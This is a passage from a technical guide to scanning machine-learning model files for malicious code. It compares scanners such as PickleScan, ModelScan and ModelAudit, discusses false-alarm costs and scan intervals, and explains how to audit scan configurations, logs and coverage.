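These intervals differ so much partly because the products respond to different triggers. JFrog's short interval is meant to catch new and updated uploads quickly, so it is a poor guide to how often a company should rescan a private model that hasn't changed. Cisco's tool monitors small components that people may edit at any time. It compares each one with a stored copy and also runs a scanner, so it can detect changes in both the files and the findings. Microsoft's weekly scan implies an average delay of 3.5 days, which would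 suit the medium tier above but not the high one.

Hugging Face's current policy page mentions scans only when someone commits a change, though an earlier version also promised a scan whenever someone visited a repository. A result may therefore be as old as the last commit, so a model finished two years ago might carry a two-year-old result. A company should scan its own copy with current rules, even if many people have already downloaded the model.

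Scanning described as "continuous" may also not cover every new file. In October 2025, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) announced that VirusTotal was continuously scanning more than 2.2 million public repositories. But in the process it describes, the hub only looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database when someone visits a page, and shows any existing result. It does not send the file to VirusTotal, so a newly fine-tuned model will usually have no result.

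Such a lookup can still improve over time. VirusTotal (2025) said that it was adding support for PickleScan, SafePickle and ModelScan, so a file it analyses again could receive a different verdict. But ReversingLabs warns that a hash query returns the most recent stored result and does not start a rescan. ReversingLabs does repeat its antivirus scans automatically in some cases, such as 24 hours after a file of special interest first appears. A company that checks its models every week through hash queries may therefore get the same old result each time.

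### The missing evidence on intervals

Searches have so far found no study that measures the benefit of one scanning interval over another. Standards and product documentation give intervals without data on how many attacks a shorter interval would have caught. Lan and colleagues tested one version of each scanner and left comparing successive versions to future work.

This comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a fixed set of malicious files, scan it with every version of a scanner released over several years, and record when a version first detected each file. This would show how often updates change a verdict and how long attacks typically go undetected. A company could then use real dates in the delay model instead of a random moment.

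A company's own detections are unlikely to show how often it should scan. The hub scans described earlier confirmed that between one in 45,000 and one in 1,250 models were malicious. At those rates, a collection of 2,000 models would contain between 0.04 and 1.6 malicious ones on average, so a year without a detection would be unsurprising however often the company scanned. Changes in a model's scan result are more common and easier to learn from. If the company logs what triggered each scan and whether the result differed from the previous one, it can see which triggers produce new information.

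## Choosing and combining scanners

A company should decide whether to accept pickle files before it compares scanners. If it refuses them, it needs a scanner mainly to enforce that rule and to check other formats, chat templates and bundled code. If it accepts them, it depends on the scanner to find code that would run on its machines.

### Whether to accept pickles

The company can require safetensors, load pickles only through a restricted loader, or accept any pickle that passes a scan. The table compares these policies on the PickleBall collection, using tests by Kellas and colleagues and by Ali and Case. It leaves out the one harmless file labeled malicious in the collection.

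| Policy | Harmless pickles refused, of 252 | Malicious pickles let through, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Require safetensors | 252, unless a safetensors version exists | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 95 | 0 |
| PickleBall's restricted loader | 51 | 0 |
| PickleScan, blocking every alert | 16 | 4 |
| ModelScan, blocking every alert | 16 | 8 |

Requiring safetensors rules out fewer models than the first row suggests, because this collection contains only pickles. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories, but only about 21% offered nothing else. Pickles are less common in newer repositories. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, and some of those may also offer safetensors. A company starting a new project would therefore lose fewer than one in ten candidates. A company that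 maintains older models could lose more, since 29 of the 100 most downloaded models in March 2025 came only as pickles.

A restricted loader refuses fewer models. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's would refuse at least one file in 15.4% of pickle-only repositories, which works out to about 3% of all popular repositories. Users can add functions to PyTorch's list of allowed functions, but they have to judge whether each one is safe. Fickling can also work as a restricted loader. According to Trail of Bits, one line at the start of a program makes Fickling check every import while a pickle loads and stop at any that isn't on its machine-learning allowlist.

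Relying on a scan means refusing the fewest models, but the table overstates how well scanners detect malicious files because most of the malicious files were ones that scanners had already found. Ali and Case later ran ModelShield, their behavioural scanner, on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. PickleScan detected 23 of the 41, and ModelScan detected 12.

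A reasonable default is to require safetensors, allow exceptions only through a restricted loader, and scan the files in both cases. If the loader refuses a model that the company needs, someone should review the file and convert it on an isolated machine.

### Selection criteria

The criteria below are in order of importance, because if a scanner fails an early one, the later ones may be irrelevant. For example, a scanner's speed doesn't matter if it can't open the company's files.

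The first criterion is whether the scanner supports the formats the company uses. This table condenses a March 2026 comparison in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* by Chhabria, who works for Promptfoo, ModelAudit's maker.

| Format | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch | Yes | .pt and .pth | Yes | Yes |
| Joblib | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
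| NumPy | Yes | No | .npy only | Yes |
| Keras, TensorFlow SavedModel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safetensors, GGUF, ONNX | No | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" means only that the tool is designed to read the format. Fickling, for example, could not read the PyTorch archives in one of Ali and Case's tests. The company should measure the decision rate on its own files. Published rates are a weak substitute because they vary with the files tested. ModelScan reached a verdict on about 50% of the labelled families in the eBay benchmark and 79% of the files in PickleBench.

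The next most important criterion is how many attacks a scanner misses. It ranks ahead of false alarms because a single missed file can expose every password on a machine. Of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, Fickling detected 33 and ModelAudit detected 38. ModelAudit hung on the other three, so a company using it would have stopped all 41 if it had set a time limit and blocked any model whose scan didn't finish. The sample contains only models that ModelShield detected, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks ModelShield misses.

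After false alarms, covered in the next part, the company should look at how a scanner handles errors. According to its PyPI page, ModelAudit reports when it has read only part of a file, and it reports RAR archives as unsupported instead of skipping them. Some of its checks need optional components, so two companies with the same version can have different coverage. Its `doctor` command lists the unavailable checks.

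A good scan report identifies the file, the rule it broke and the evidence. Daystrom's *Model Security Operations*, a guide to a command-line tool for Palo Alto Networks' scanner, shows a real result for Microsoft's DialoGPT-medium. The scanner blocked the model for failing one of eleven rules, the one on approved file formats, because it included a pickle and other unapproved files. The model passed the other rules, including those on harmful code. A reader who saw only the word "blocked" might have reported an attack. The file list also shows that the scanner skipped four of the twelve files, one of which appears to contain weights for another framework.

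ModelScan's page on PyPI advises users to contact the model's author immediately about any issue. This may clear up an honest mistake, but the reply can't be trusted if the author is the attacker.

Confidentiality depends on what data a scanner sends outside the company. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, sends extracts from each file to an outside language model by default. ModelAudit scans files locally without uploading their contents, but it can send its maker usage data that includes cleaned-up model names. A company can turn off this reporting with one setting, and should do so before scanning a model whose name reveals an unannounced product.

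Speed matters less than maintenance, since most of these tools take seconds per file. Chhabria counted 12 published security advisories for Fickling and more than 60 for PickleScan. A long list means that a tool has had many flaws, but also that people look for them and publish what they find, so a scanner with no advisories may have had less scrutiny. The company should ask how quickly the developers fix reported flaws and when they last released a version.

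### The cost of false alarms

The next table shows how many alerts 1,000 harmless pickle-based files would produce, and how long staff would need to review them at ten minutes per alert. The ModelAudit rate comes from Ali and Case, and the others from Qin and colleagues.

| Scanner | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 36.1% | 361 | 60 hours |
| PickleScan | 25.1% | 251 | 42 hours |
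| ModelScan | 4.9% | 49 | 8 hours |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 7 | 1.2 hours |

The rates come from different collections of files, so small differences mean little. On the files where DITTO's rate was 0.7%, PickleScan's was 28.7%, which would mean 287 alerts instead of 251. The estimate of ModelScan's review time is also too low, because ModelScan gave no verdict on about a fifth of the files in that test, and someone would have to deal with those too.

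Almost all alerts are false because real attacks are rare. Suppose 8 of 10,000 files are malicious, the rate Ali and Case confirmed in a sample of models from public hubs, and both scanners detect all eight. PickleScan would also flag about 2,508 harmless files, so only one alert in 315 would be real, and staff would spend about 52 hours reviewing alerts for each attack they found. DITTO would flag about 70 harmless files, so one alert in ten would be real, and staff would spend about 1.6 hours per attack. False alarms can also cause missed attacks, because a reviewer who has approved 300 harmless files in a row may approve the next one without reading it.

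Actual workloads may be lighter. Four scanners together flagged only 565 (5.7%) of the 10,000 models in that sample, presumably because many of the models contained no pickles. A company should therefore apply these rates to the number of pickles it receives, not the number of models.

Reviewers can also examine recurring causes of rejection instead of individual files. Kellas and colleagues found that, across 219 repositories, only 36 functions accounted for all the files that PyTorch's loader would refuse. A reviewer could examine each common use of a function once and write a rule for it. The rule must describe how the file uses the function, because approving the name alone would also let through attacks that use the same function.

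Scanner makers' own test results need caution. Chhabria reports that ModelAudit raised no false alarms in a final run on 100 models, yet it flagged 91 of 252 harmless models in Ali and Case's test. The gap is too large to be chance. Promptfoo, which makes ModelAudit, had repeatedly adjusted the scanner to stop it flagging legitimate Hugging Face models, which probably made its own test easier. Promptfoo may also count more kinds of alert as correct than Ali and Case do. Chhabria presents some models as attacks that other scanners missed, but describes only a risky loading pattern in them and no harmful action. Trail of Bits reports that its scanner, Fickling, caught every malicious file in the company's own test, but the company had made those files by adding attacks to harmless ones.

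### Combining scanners

Using several scanners helps only if they make different mistakes. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the 70 malicious and 65 benign families in the eBay benchmark. Lan and colleagues report the first two results, and the other three follow from their counts.

| Rule | Malicious families stopped | Benign families stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit alone | 70 | 60 |
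| Block if any of ModelAudit, ModelScan and Fickling flags the file | 70 | 60 |
| Block only if both ModelScan and ModelAudit flag the file | 22 | 0 |
| ModelScan first, then ModelAudit if ModelScan is undecided | 70 | 20 |
| ModelScan alone, with undecided files blocked | 70 | 20 |

Under an "any tool" rule, the other scanners added no detections to ModelAudit's, because ModelAudit already detected every malicious family. Adding them also removed no false alarms, since a file stays flagged if even one scanner flags it. Requiring scanners to agree removed the false alarms but missed 48 malicious families.

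Using ModelAudit only as a second scanner reduces false alarms from 60 to 20, but blocking everything that ModelScan leaves undecided leads to exactly the same decisions. ModelAudit still gives the reviewer a specific finding to examine, which can save time.

This arrangement misses any malicious file that the first scanner passes as clean, because that file never reaches the second scanner. ModelScan passed no malicious families as clean in the eBay benchmark, but it passed some malicious files in PickleBench. A company that uses ModelScan first should therefore send high-risk files to both scanners, whatever ModelScan reports.

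In a test by Digregorio and colleagues, commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog each flagged three of seven malicious files, but together they flagged five. Using both added no false alarms, because they flagged the same two of the four benign files. The test was tiny, but it shows that treating a file as suspect if any scanner flags it can be worthwhile.

Routing by format avoids many of these problems. The company sends each file to a tool or check suited to it:

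- Pickle-based files go to a pickle scanner, with a second scanner for undecided or high-risk files.
- GGUF files go to a structure check and a comparison with the approved chat template.
- Python files go to code review.
- Anything else stays in quarantine until someone assigns it a check.

The router should go by a file's contents, not its name, and route each file in an archive separately.

Simple checks can add more protection than another scanner. One of the models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. None of the hub's scanners had detected it in three days, during which it recorded 108 downloads. It was presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Comparing the file's size with the model's stated size would have exposed it.

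A behavioural scanner such as ModelShield can help staff decide which alerts to review first, but it shouldn't clear files by itself. Ali and Case found that ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models among the 565 that the static scanners had flagged. A company that used it to dismiss alerts would have released the other three.

### Open-source and commercial options

These are the main options as of late 2026. The format counts for the four free tools come from Chhabria's comparison, and those for Prisma AIRS and Defender for Cloud come from their vendors. Counts from different sources are not directly comparable, because the sources may group formats differently.

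| Product | Owner | Terms | Formats | Independent accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Independent open-source project | Free | About 4 | Several, on pickles |
| Fickling | Trail of Bits | Free | About 2 | Several, on pickles |
| ModelScan | Palo Alto Networks | Free | About 8 | Several, mainly on pickles |
| ModelAudit | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy | Free | More than 42 | Mainly on pickles |
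| Prisma AIRS | Palo Alto Networks | Licence required | More than 35 | Eleven files, tested on Protect AI's earlier scanner |
| JFrog | JFrog | Commercial | Includes pickle, Keras and GGUF | The same eleven files |
| Defender for Cloud | Microsoft | Preview, within a paid plan | 16 | None found |

Protect AI, which created ModelScan, now belongs to Palo Alto Networks. ModelScan remains free, but its owner has a commercial reason to add new formats to the paid product first. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which develops ModelAudit, and would continue to develop its open-source project. OpenAI also publishes models, so if the purchase goes through, ModelAudit may be used to scan its owner's files. ModelAudit's MIT licence reduces the risk, because anyone can keep developing the existing code if the owner loses interest.

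Prisma AIRS covers several kinds of AI security, and Palo Alto Networks now calls the part that scans models AI Supply Chain Security. It can scan models without moving them out of the customer's environment, which suits confidential models. According to the company's *Scan a Local Model*, file filters do not apply to models on a local disk, so users cannot accidentally filter out important files when scanning them.

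Palo Alto Networks also advertises a response time under 200 milliseconds and more than three million third-party artifacts scanned in advance. Reading a 16 GB model in 200 milliseconds would require 80 GB a second, far more than ordinary storage can deliver, so the advertised time is probably for looking up an existing result. A buyer would need to ask how long it takes to scan a new private model.

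A company that already stores its software with JFrog may find JFrog's scanner convenient, but there is little independent evidence on its accuracy. Although JFrog designed the scanner to reduce false alarms, it raised two false alarms on the four benign files in Digregorio and colleagues' test.

Microsoft offers model scanning as a preview feature for models stored in Azure Machine Learning. It does not charge extra for scans during the preview, but does not guarantee that the feature will stay in the same plan afterwards. Its 10 GB file limit and lack of support for private links rule it out for some companies. We found no independent test of its accuracy, so a buyer should give more weight to a trial on its own files.

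GGUF is the largest gap for all these products. ModelAudit's PyPI page lists scanners for GGUF files and Jinja2 templates, but no published test shows whether any product reliably detects a template that only inserts misleading text.

### An acceptance test

A company can fill some of these gaps with a test that takes a day or two. The company should use the same scanner version and settings as in production, run everything on an isolated machine and set the pass marks in advance.

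The false-alarm limit should reflect the time available to review alerts. If the company receives 200 pickle files a month and has two hours to review alerts at ten minutes each, it can handle 12 alerts, or 6% of the files. The other numbers below are examples.

| Test files | Number | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files from the company's own projects, in the usual mix of formats | 100 | A verdict on at least 95, and no more than 6 flagged |
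| Marked pickles, which contain code that does something visible but harmless | 20 | All flagged |
| Copies of marked pickles with misleading names | 5 | The same verdicts as the originals |
| GGUF files with unexplained data or an extra sentence in the template | 2 | Both flagged, or sent to another check |
| A truncated file, an oversized file and a file in an unsupported format | 3 | None reported as clean |

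The harmless files should include training settings, old checkpoints and adapters, because they often cause false alarms. For the marked pickles, the company can start with the public test collection from Lan and colleagues, which comes with the program that generated it. The security team should confirm what each sample does before using it.

A test this small can rule out a bad scanner, but passing it doesn't prove that a scanner is good. If the scanner flags none of the 100 harmless files, its actual false-alarm rate could still be 3%, because a scanner with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it flags all 20 marked pickles, it could still miss about 14% of similar files (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), and possibly far more of the attacks that don't resemble them.

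Some tools, such as ModelShield, may fail on the marked pickles because they look only for harmful behaviour. They might still detect real malware, but if the policy is to reject any file with planted code, the company needs another scanner.

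## Auditing scan settings and reports

An audit of MDS-02 should check whether a company scans the files it has promised to scan and whether its scan reports are reliable. The auditor can be an outside assessor or an employee who did not set up the scans. Under a separate control, the Cloud Security Alliance requires independent assessments at least once a year.

The Alliance's instructions to auditors are brief. Two of its points for application providers read, in full, "Inspect scan configurations" and "Examine scan reports". *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) reports that the AI threat frameworks it reviewed seldom come with evidence that software can read and an auditor can check. A company therefore has to decide for itself what evidence to keep, and should do so before the audit.

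### How the guidance differs by role

The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors of application providers three scenarios. If a company only uses other people's models, auditors check the company at least yearly or whenever it adopts a new model. If it trains a model from scratch, they follow the guidelines for model providers. For a company that fine-tunes or modifies a model, like the one building the customer-service assistant, the Alliance lists ten points.

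| Subject | Application provider that fine-tunes | Model provider | Orchestrated service provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Data preparation, fine-tuning, integration | The entire model lifecycle | Stages where it handles the model, such as deployment, orchestration and storage |
| Approval of the procedure | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Scanning within the build pipeline | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
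| Findings | Timely repair | Repair, and notice to the other providers | Timely repair, or hand-off to the responsible provider |
| Exemption | None | None | If it handles no model artifacts |

All three versions also cover scanning frequency, tools, settings, reports, secure hand-over and regular reviews.

A company that fine-tunes models should combine the strictest parts of these lists. Only the model provider's list refers to "all model artifacts", which includes tokenizer files and helper models. The fine-tuning list also omits two checks from the list for companies that only use models: whether the source is trustworthy, and whether the signature or hash matches. Both are worth doing for the base model and any helper models.

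A platform operator may claim an exemption by citing the Cloud Security Alliance's conflicting implementation guidelines. The auditor should accept the claim only with evidence that the operator does not store, convert or deploy model files.

### An audit checklist

The checklist below combines the three versions. The evidence and warning signs are suggestions, since the Alliance does not specify them.

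| Point to audit | Evidence to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Documented process | The written procedure, and the records of one model from download to production | Staff describe different steps from those in the document |
| Coverage of stages | A list of hand-over points, with scan records for each | No records from data preparation |
| Frequency against risk appetite | The tolerated delay for each risk tier, and the dates of actual scans | A weekly schedule with gaps of a month |
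| Approval | The approver's name, the date and the version of the procedure | A major change since the approval |
| Suitable tools | The formats in use, the formats each scanner reads, and accuracy tests | GGUF models and a scanner that reads only pickles |
| Scan configurations | Current settings, pipeline scripts and their change history | Only a screenshot of the settings |
| Scan reports | Full reports for a random sample of files | Only monthly summaries |
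| Timely repair or hand-off | Several findings, followed from the alert to a rescan | Closed findings with no new file and no explanation |
| Secure hand-over | Matching hashes from the sender and the recipient | No record of who received the file |
| Regular review | Changes to rules or procedures after a threat report or a failed test | The same document, approved every year without changes |

To check repairs, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model providers to sample tickets, patch logs and change approvals under a neighbouring control on software vulnerabilities. The same method works for scan findings, but an auditor should not select tickets by vulnerability number. According to the documentation for DefectDojo, a system for tracking security findings, ModelScan reports unsafe functions rather than known vulnerabilities, so its findings have no such number and a search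 by number would miss them all.

### Reviewing the settings

The auditor should read the settings from the running system, because a policy document describes only what the company intended. ModelAudit does not support configuration files, according to Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage*, so users set its limits and exclusions in the command that starts it, and the auditor has to read the pipeline scripts to find them. ModelScan can take its settings from a file, in which case the auditor needs both the file and its change history.

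**Versions.** The auditor should record the scanner's version and, if its rules update separately, their date. Even the right version may lack an optional component. For example, ModelAudit cannot scan older Keras files without the h5py library.

**Time and size limits.** A limit is harmless if the scanner reports every file that exceeds it. The antivirus program ClamAV does not do this by default. It stops reading a file at the size limit and marks it "OK", according to a note that Open Build Service, a platform for packaging Linux software, distributes with the program. In *Alarm for big files*, Snyder, who works on ClamAV's development at Cisco, answered a user's question in September 2025 by pointing to the AlertExceedsMax setting, which raises an alert when a file exceeds a size or time limit. The alert contains the word "FOUND" but does not mean that the file is infected, so the company's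 software has to treat it as an incomplete scan.

**Excluded paths and formats.** Exclusions can be hard to spot because they may be in the rule that starts the scan rather than in the scanner's settings. A sample pipeline from Promptfoo starts a scan when someone changes a file in the models folder, or a file elsewhere with one of five endings, such as .pkl or .pt. A changed GGUF or safetensors file outside that folder would not start a scan. ModelAudit also lets users run only selected scanners. This is useful for a quick investigation, but if the option stays in the script, the pipeline may check only pickles. PyPI lists a strict mode that scans all file types and fails on warnings. If a high-risk pipeline does not use it, the auditor should ask why.

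**Exceptions.** Each exception should identify one file by its hash and record the accepted warning, the reason, the approver and an end date. An exception for every file called `training_args.bin` is too broad, because an attacker could give a malicious file that name.

The auditor needs to know whether a failed scan blocks the file. *securegit*, an open-source program that can run ModelScan, can make an error look like a clean result. In the code published in Docs.rs' *securegit 0.8.5*, the program returns an empty list of findings if ModelScan reports that it received no supported files, or if the program cannot read ModelScan's output. Anyone who sees only the empty list cannot tell these cases from a completed scan that found nothing.

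Promptfoo's samples also show that a few lines of a script can determine whether a pipeline stops when a scan finds a problem. One stops on a scan error or a critical finding but lets warnings through, which would break a policy of quarantining files with warnings. Another continues after a failed scan so that it can upload the report, then stops the pipeline in a final step. If a team left out that step, the pipeline would upload the report but keep running after a failed scan.

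### What the log should contain

The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to log each scan's configuration, model identifier, time, lifecycle stage and results. Commercial and free scanners record most but not all of this. The table compares the fields in Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* with those in ModelAudit's reports.

| Required field | Palo Alto Networks | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|
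| Configuration | Scanner version, name of the rule group, number of active rules | Scanner version and the options in the command |
| Model identifier | Address, name and version | File names and hashes |
| Time | Start of the scan | Time of each check |
| Lifecycle stage | Only if the user adds a label | Not listed |
| Results | Allowed, blocked or error; numbers of files scanned and skipped; violations | Findings, with their severity and location |

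Neither product fills in the lifecycle stage automatically, so the pipeline has to add it. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether a scan took place before training or only before release.

The Palo Alto Networks log has no field for a file hash. Its example of a model version is "main", which usually refers to the latest state of a repository and changes whenever the developer updates the model. Two records with the same name and version could therefore describe different files. A company that uses this product should store each file's hash alongside the scan's unique number, the only field that every log entry must have.

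The number of active rules can also mislead, because it would stay the same if someone disabled an important rule and enabled a trivial one. The auditor should ask for the full list of rules on the date of the scan, showing whether each was disabled, set to warn only or set to block.

### A clean report that hides unread files

The following report is invented. It describes a scan of the customer-service assistant shortly before release.

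| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | support-assistant-v3 |
| Stage | Integration |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 02:10 |
| Scanner | Version 2.4, with rules from 3 June 2026 |
| Settings | Limits of 300 seconds and 10 GB per file; Python files excluded |
| Files | 12 found, 8 scanned, 3 skipped, 1 timed out |
| Issues | 0 |
| Result | No issues found |

The auditor begins with the company's manifest, which lists all 14 files in the release. The report accounts for only 12 because the scanner's settings made it remove two Python files before it started counting.

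Next, the auditor asks for the names of the skipped files. ModelScan lists them only if the user requests it, so a company may need to run the scan again to find out. The complete picture looks like this:

| Files in the release | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, tokenizer files and the adapter | 8 | Scanned, no issues |
| The merged model in GGUF format, 16 GB | 1 | Skipped because it was too large |
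| The chat template and a word list | 2 | Skipped because the scanner does not support them |
| The optimizer state, a pickle | 1 | Timed out |
| Bundled Python code | 2 | Excluded |

The scanner returned a verdict on 8 of 14 files, or 57%. It did not finish reading the model that customers will use, the chat template, the pickle or the Python code, which is where the attacks described earlier were hidden. The optimizer state should not have been in the release.

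The auditor then finds out why the release went ahead. The scanner returned exit code 2, which means the scan failed, but the pipeline script stops only for exit code 1. The rules were also 133 days old, although the company's schedule requires a daily check for new rules in this risk tier. The report identifies the model only by name, so even the eight clean results might belong to an earlier version of the files.

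An accurate summary would be "8 of 14 files scanned with no issues found; 6 files without a verdict; release not approved". The company should fix the script, rescan the release and look for other models that passed in the same way.

Some gaps in scan coverage appear only in the details of a report. For example, a size limit kept ModelAudit from reading one of an ONNX model's 81 blocks of weights, and its report on Hugging Face recorded this as a coverage gap in the technical details of a single check. An auditor can find such entries by searching the full report for words like "skipped", "timeout", "oversized" and "coverage".

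### Three tests of the scanning process

The auditor can test separately for unscanned files, altered records and pipelines that ignore scan results, which reading reports cannot reveal.

#### Matching the inventory to the scan records

The auditor needs a complete inventory of artifacts to compare with the scan records. For audits of secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends taking the list of models from registries and experiment-tracking systems, then checking it against training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. A scanning audit should also include download logs and records of loaded files, which may reveal helper models that nobody registered.

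The auditor then computes the hash of each file and looks for a completed scan of the same hash. Suppose the inventory lists 240 artifacts and the auditor finds six more in the loading logs. Of these 246, 226 have a matching scan, nine changed after their last scan and 11 have no scan at all. The scanned share is 226 ÷ 246, or 92%. Comparing by name would have counted the nine changed files as scanned and given 96%.

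The dates matter too, because a scan on Tuesday is too late if a training machine loaded the pickle on Monday, even if the hashes match.

Lan and colleagues kept records of this quality for the eBay benchmark. They hashed every file before scanning and confirmed that running three scanners on 170 files had produced 510 results, with none missing or duplicated. A company that signs its models can draw part of the inventory from what the Coalition for Secure AI calls integrity claims, each of which ties a model to a hash.

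#### Repeating a sample of scans

The auditor can rescan a random sample of the model files with the same scanner version, rules and settings as the original scans. Most scanners should return identical results. A difference suggests that the record is wrong, the original scan used different settings from those in the log, or someone altered the report. The auditor should use a separately installed copy of the scanner on an isolated machine.

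Stored results can invalidate this test, and ModelAudit can reuse earlier results unless the user sets the `--no-cache` option listed on PyPI. Scanners that use a language model need several runs per file.

If a second run with the latest rules finds something new, the original record may still have been accurate, but the company should have rescanned the file sooner. Rescanning takes little computer time. At its median speed in the eBay benchmark, ModelScan would need about 14 minutes for 59 files.

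#### Submitting marked files

To test whether the pipeline acts on a scan result, the auditor submits a harmless file that the scanner is known to flag. The auditor then checks whether the pipeline stops the file, whether an alert reaches the right person and how long that person takes to respond. The acceptance test described earlier covers whether a scanner recognises such files.

Each hand-over point needs its own test, because different teams may have set up their pipelines differently. Three files are enough for each:

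- a marked pickle, which the pipeline should block
- a harmless file above the size limit, which should go to quarantine
- a harmless file in an unsupported format, which should also go to quarantine

The assistant has eight hand-over points, so the full test takes 24 submissions. The security team's manager should approve the test in advance, but the people who handle alerts should not know the date. The auditor must record the hash of each file, make sure it would do no damage if it got through, and remove every copy afterwards.

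### How many records to check

An auditor who cannot check every artifact can check a random sample. The auditor should draw the sample from the inventory, not from the scan records, because unscanned files have no scan records. The auditor must also decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a missing scan, an incomplete scan that the company treated as clean, or a hash that does not match.

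Suppose 5% of all artifacts would fail. The chance that a random artifact passes is 0.95, so the chance that *n* of them all pass is:

*chance of no failures = 0.95ⁿ*

If 5% of artifacts fail, a random sample of 59 has a 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048 chance of containing no failures. Finding none therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance is 0.051.

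The table shows the sample needed for other limits, and for a sample that contains one failure.

| Failures found | To support a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size before starting. Someone who finds a failure among 59 artifacts and keeps adding more until the numbers look acceptable no longer has 95% confidence in the result. With one failure in 59, the auditor can claim only that the failure rate is below about 8%.

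These figures assume a large collection. A smaller one needs fewer checks. Finding no failures in a sample of 51 from 200 artifacts supports the same conclusion as finding none in a sample of 59 from a large collection.

The result applies to the whole collection, not to each part. If only four of the 59 artifacts came from data preparation, four passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% at that stage. An auditor who suspects a particular stage, format or team should sample it separately.

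### The limits of a passed audit

A company can pass every test above by running its scanners and acting on the results, yet still have a malicious model that the scanners cannot detect. ClamAV, for example, flagged none of the malicious files in the test by Digregorio and colleagues, so a company that scanned every model only with ClamAV could have perfect records but almost no protection. The auditor should therefore examine the evidence for a scanner's accuracy as closely as the scan records. Even an accurate static scanner cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights.

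Sampling can also miss rare failures. In a collection of 2,000 artifacts, a failure rate just under 5% could mean almost 100 artifacts without a valid scan, and an attacker needs only one. It makes sense to check every artifact in the highest risk tier and sample the rest.

An audit also covers only a past period. Someone can change a time limit or add an exclusion the next day, so the company needs figures it can track between audits.

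### Measures to track

The Cloud Security Alliance asks companies to collect overall figures from their scan logs, such as the rate of detected issues and any errors. That rate is hard to interpret, since it could fall because files are safer or because the scanner is broken. Five other measures are easier to act on.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of artifacts scanned | Artifacts with a completed scan of their current hash ÷ all artifacts that need one | It leaves out files missing from the inventory |
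| Incomplete scans | Files without a verdict ÷ all files submitted for scanning | It leaves out files that a setting excluded |
| Age of rules | Days between the release of the rules and the scan | Old rules may be the newest available |
| Time to resolution | Days from an alert to a repaired, replaced or approved file | An average of closed cases leaves out the open ones |
| Expired exceptions | Exceptions still in force after their end date | It is zero if no exception has an end date |

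Reports should list the share of files scanned and the share of incomplete scans separately from any measure of accuracy, as Qin and colleagues do in their comparison.

The company should report the median time to resolution and the age of the oldest open finding. If staff resolve nine findings in two days each and leave a tenth open for three months, the median for closed findings is two days and doesn't reflect the delay.

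Totals can also hide a gap in one format. Suppose a company has scanned 194 of its 200 artifacts, or 97%, but the other six are its only GGUF models and the ones it has deployed. It has then scanned none of its deployed models. The company should calculate each measure separately by format, stage and risk tier.
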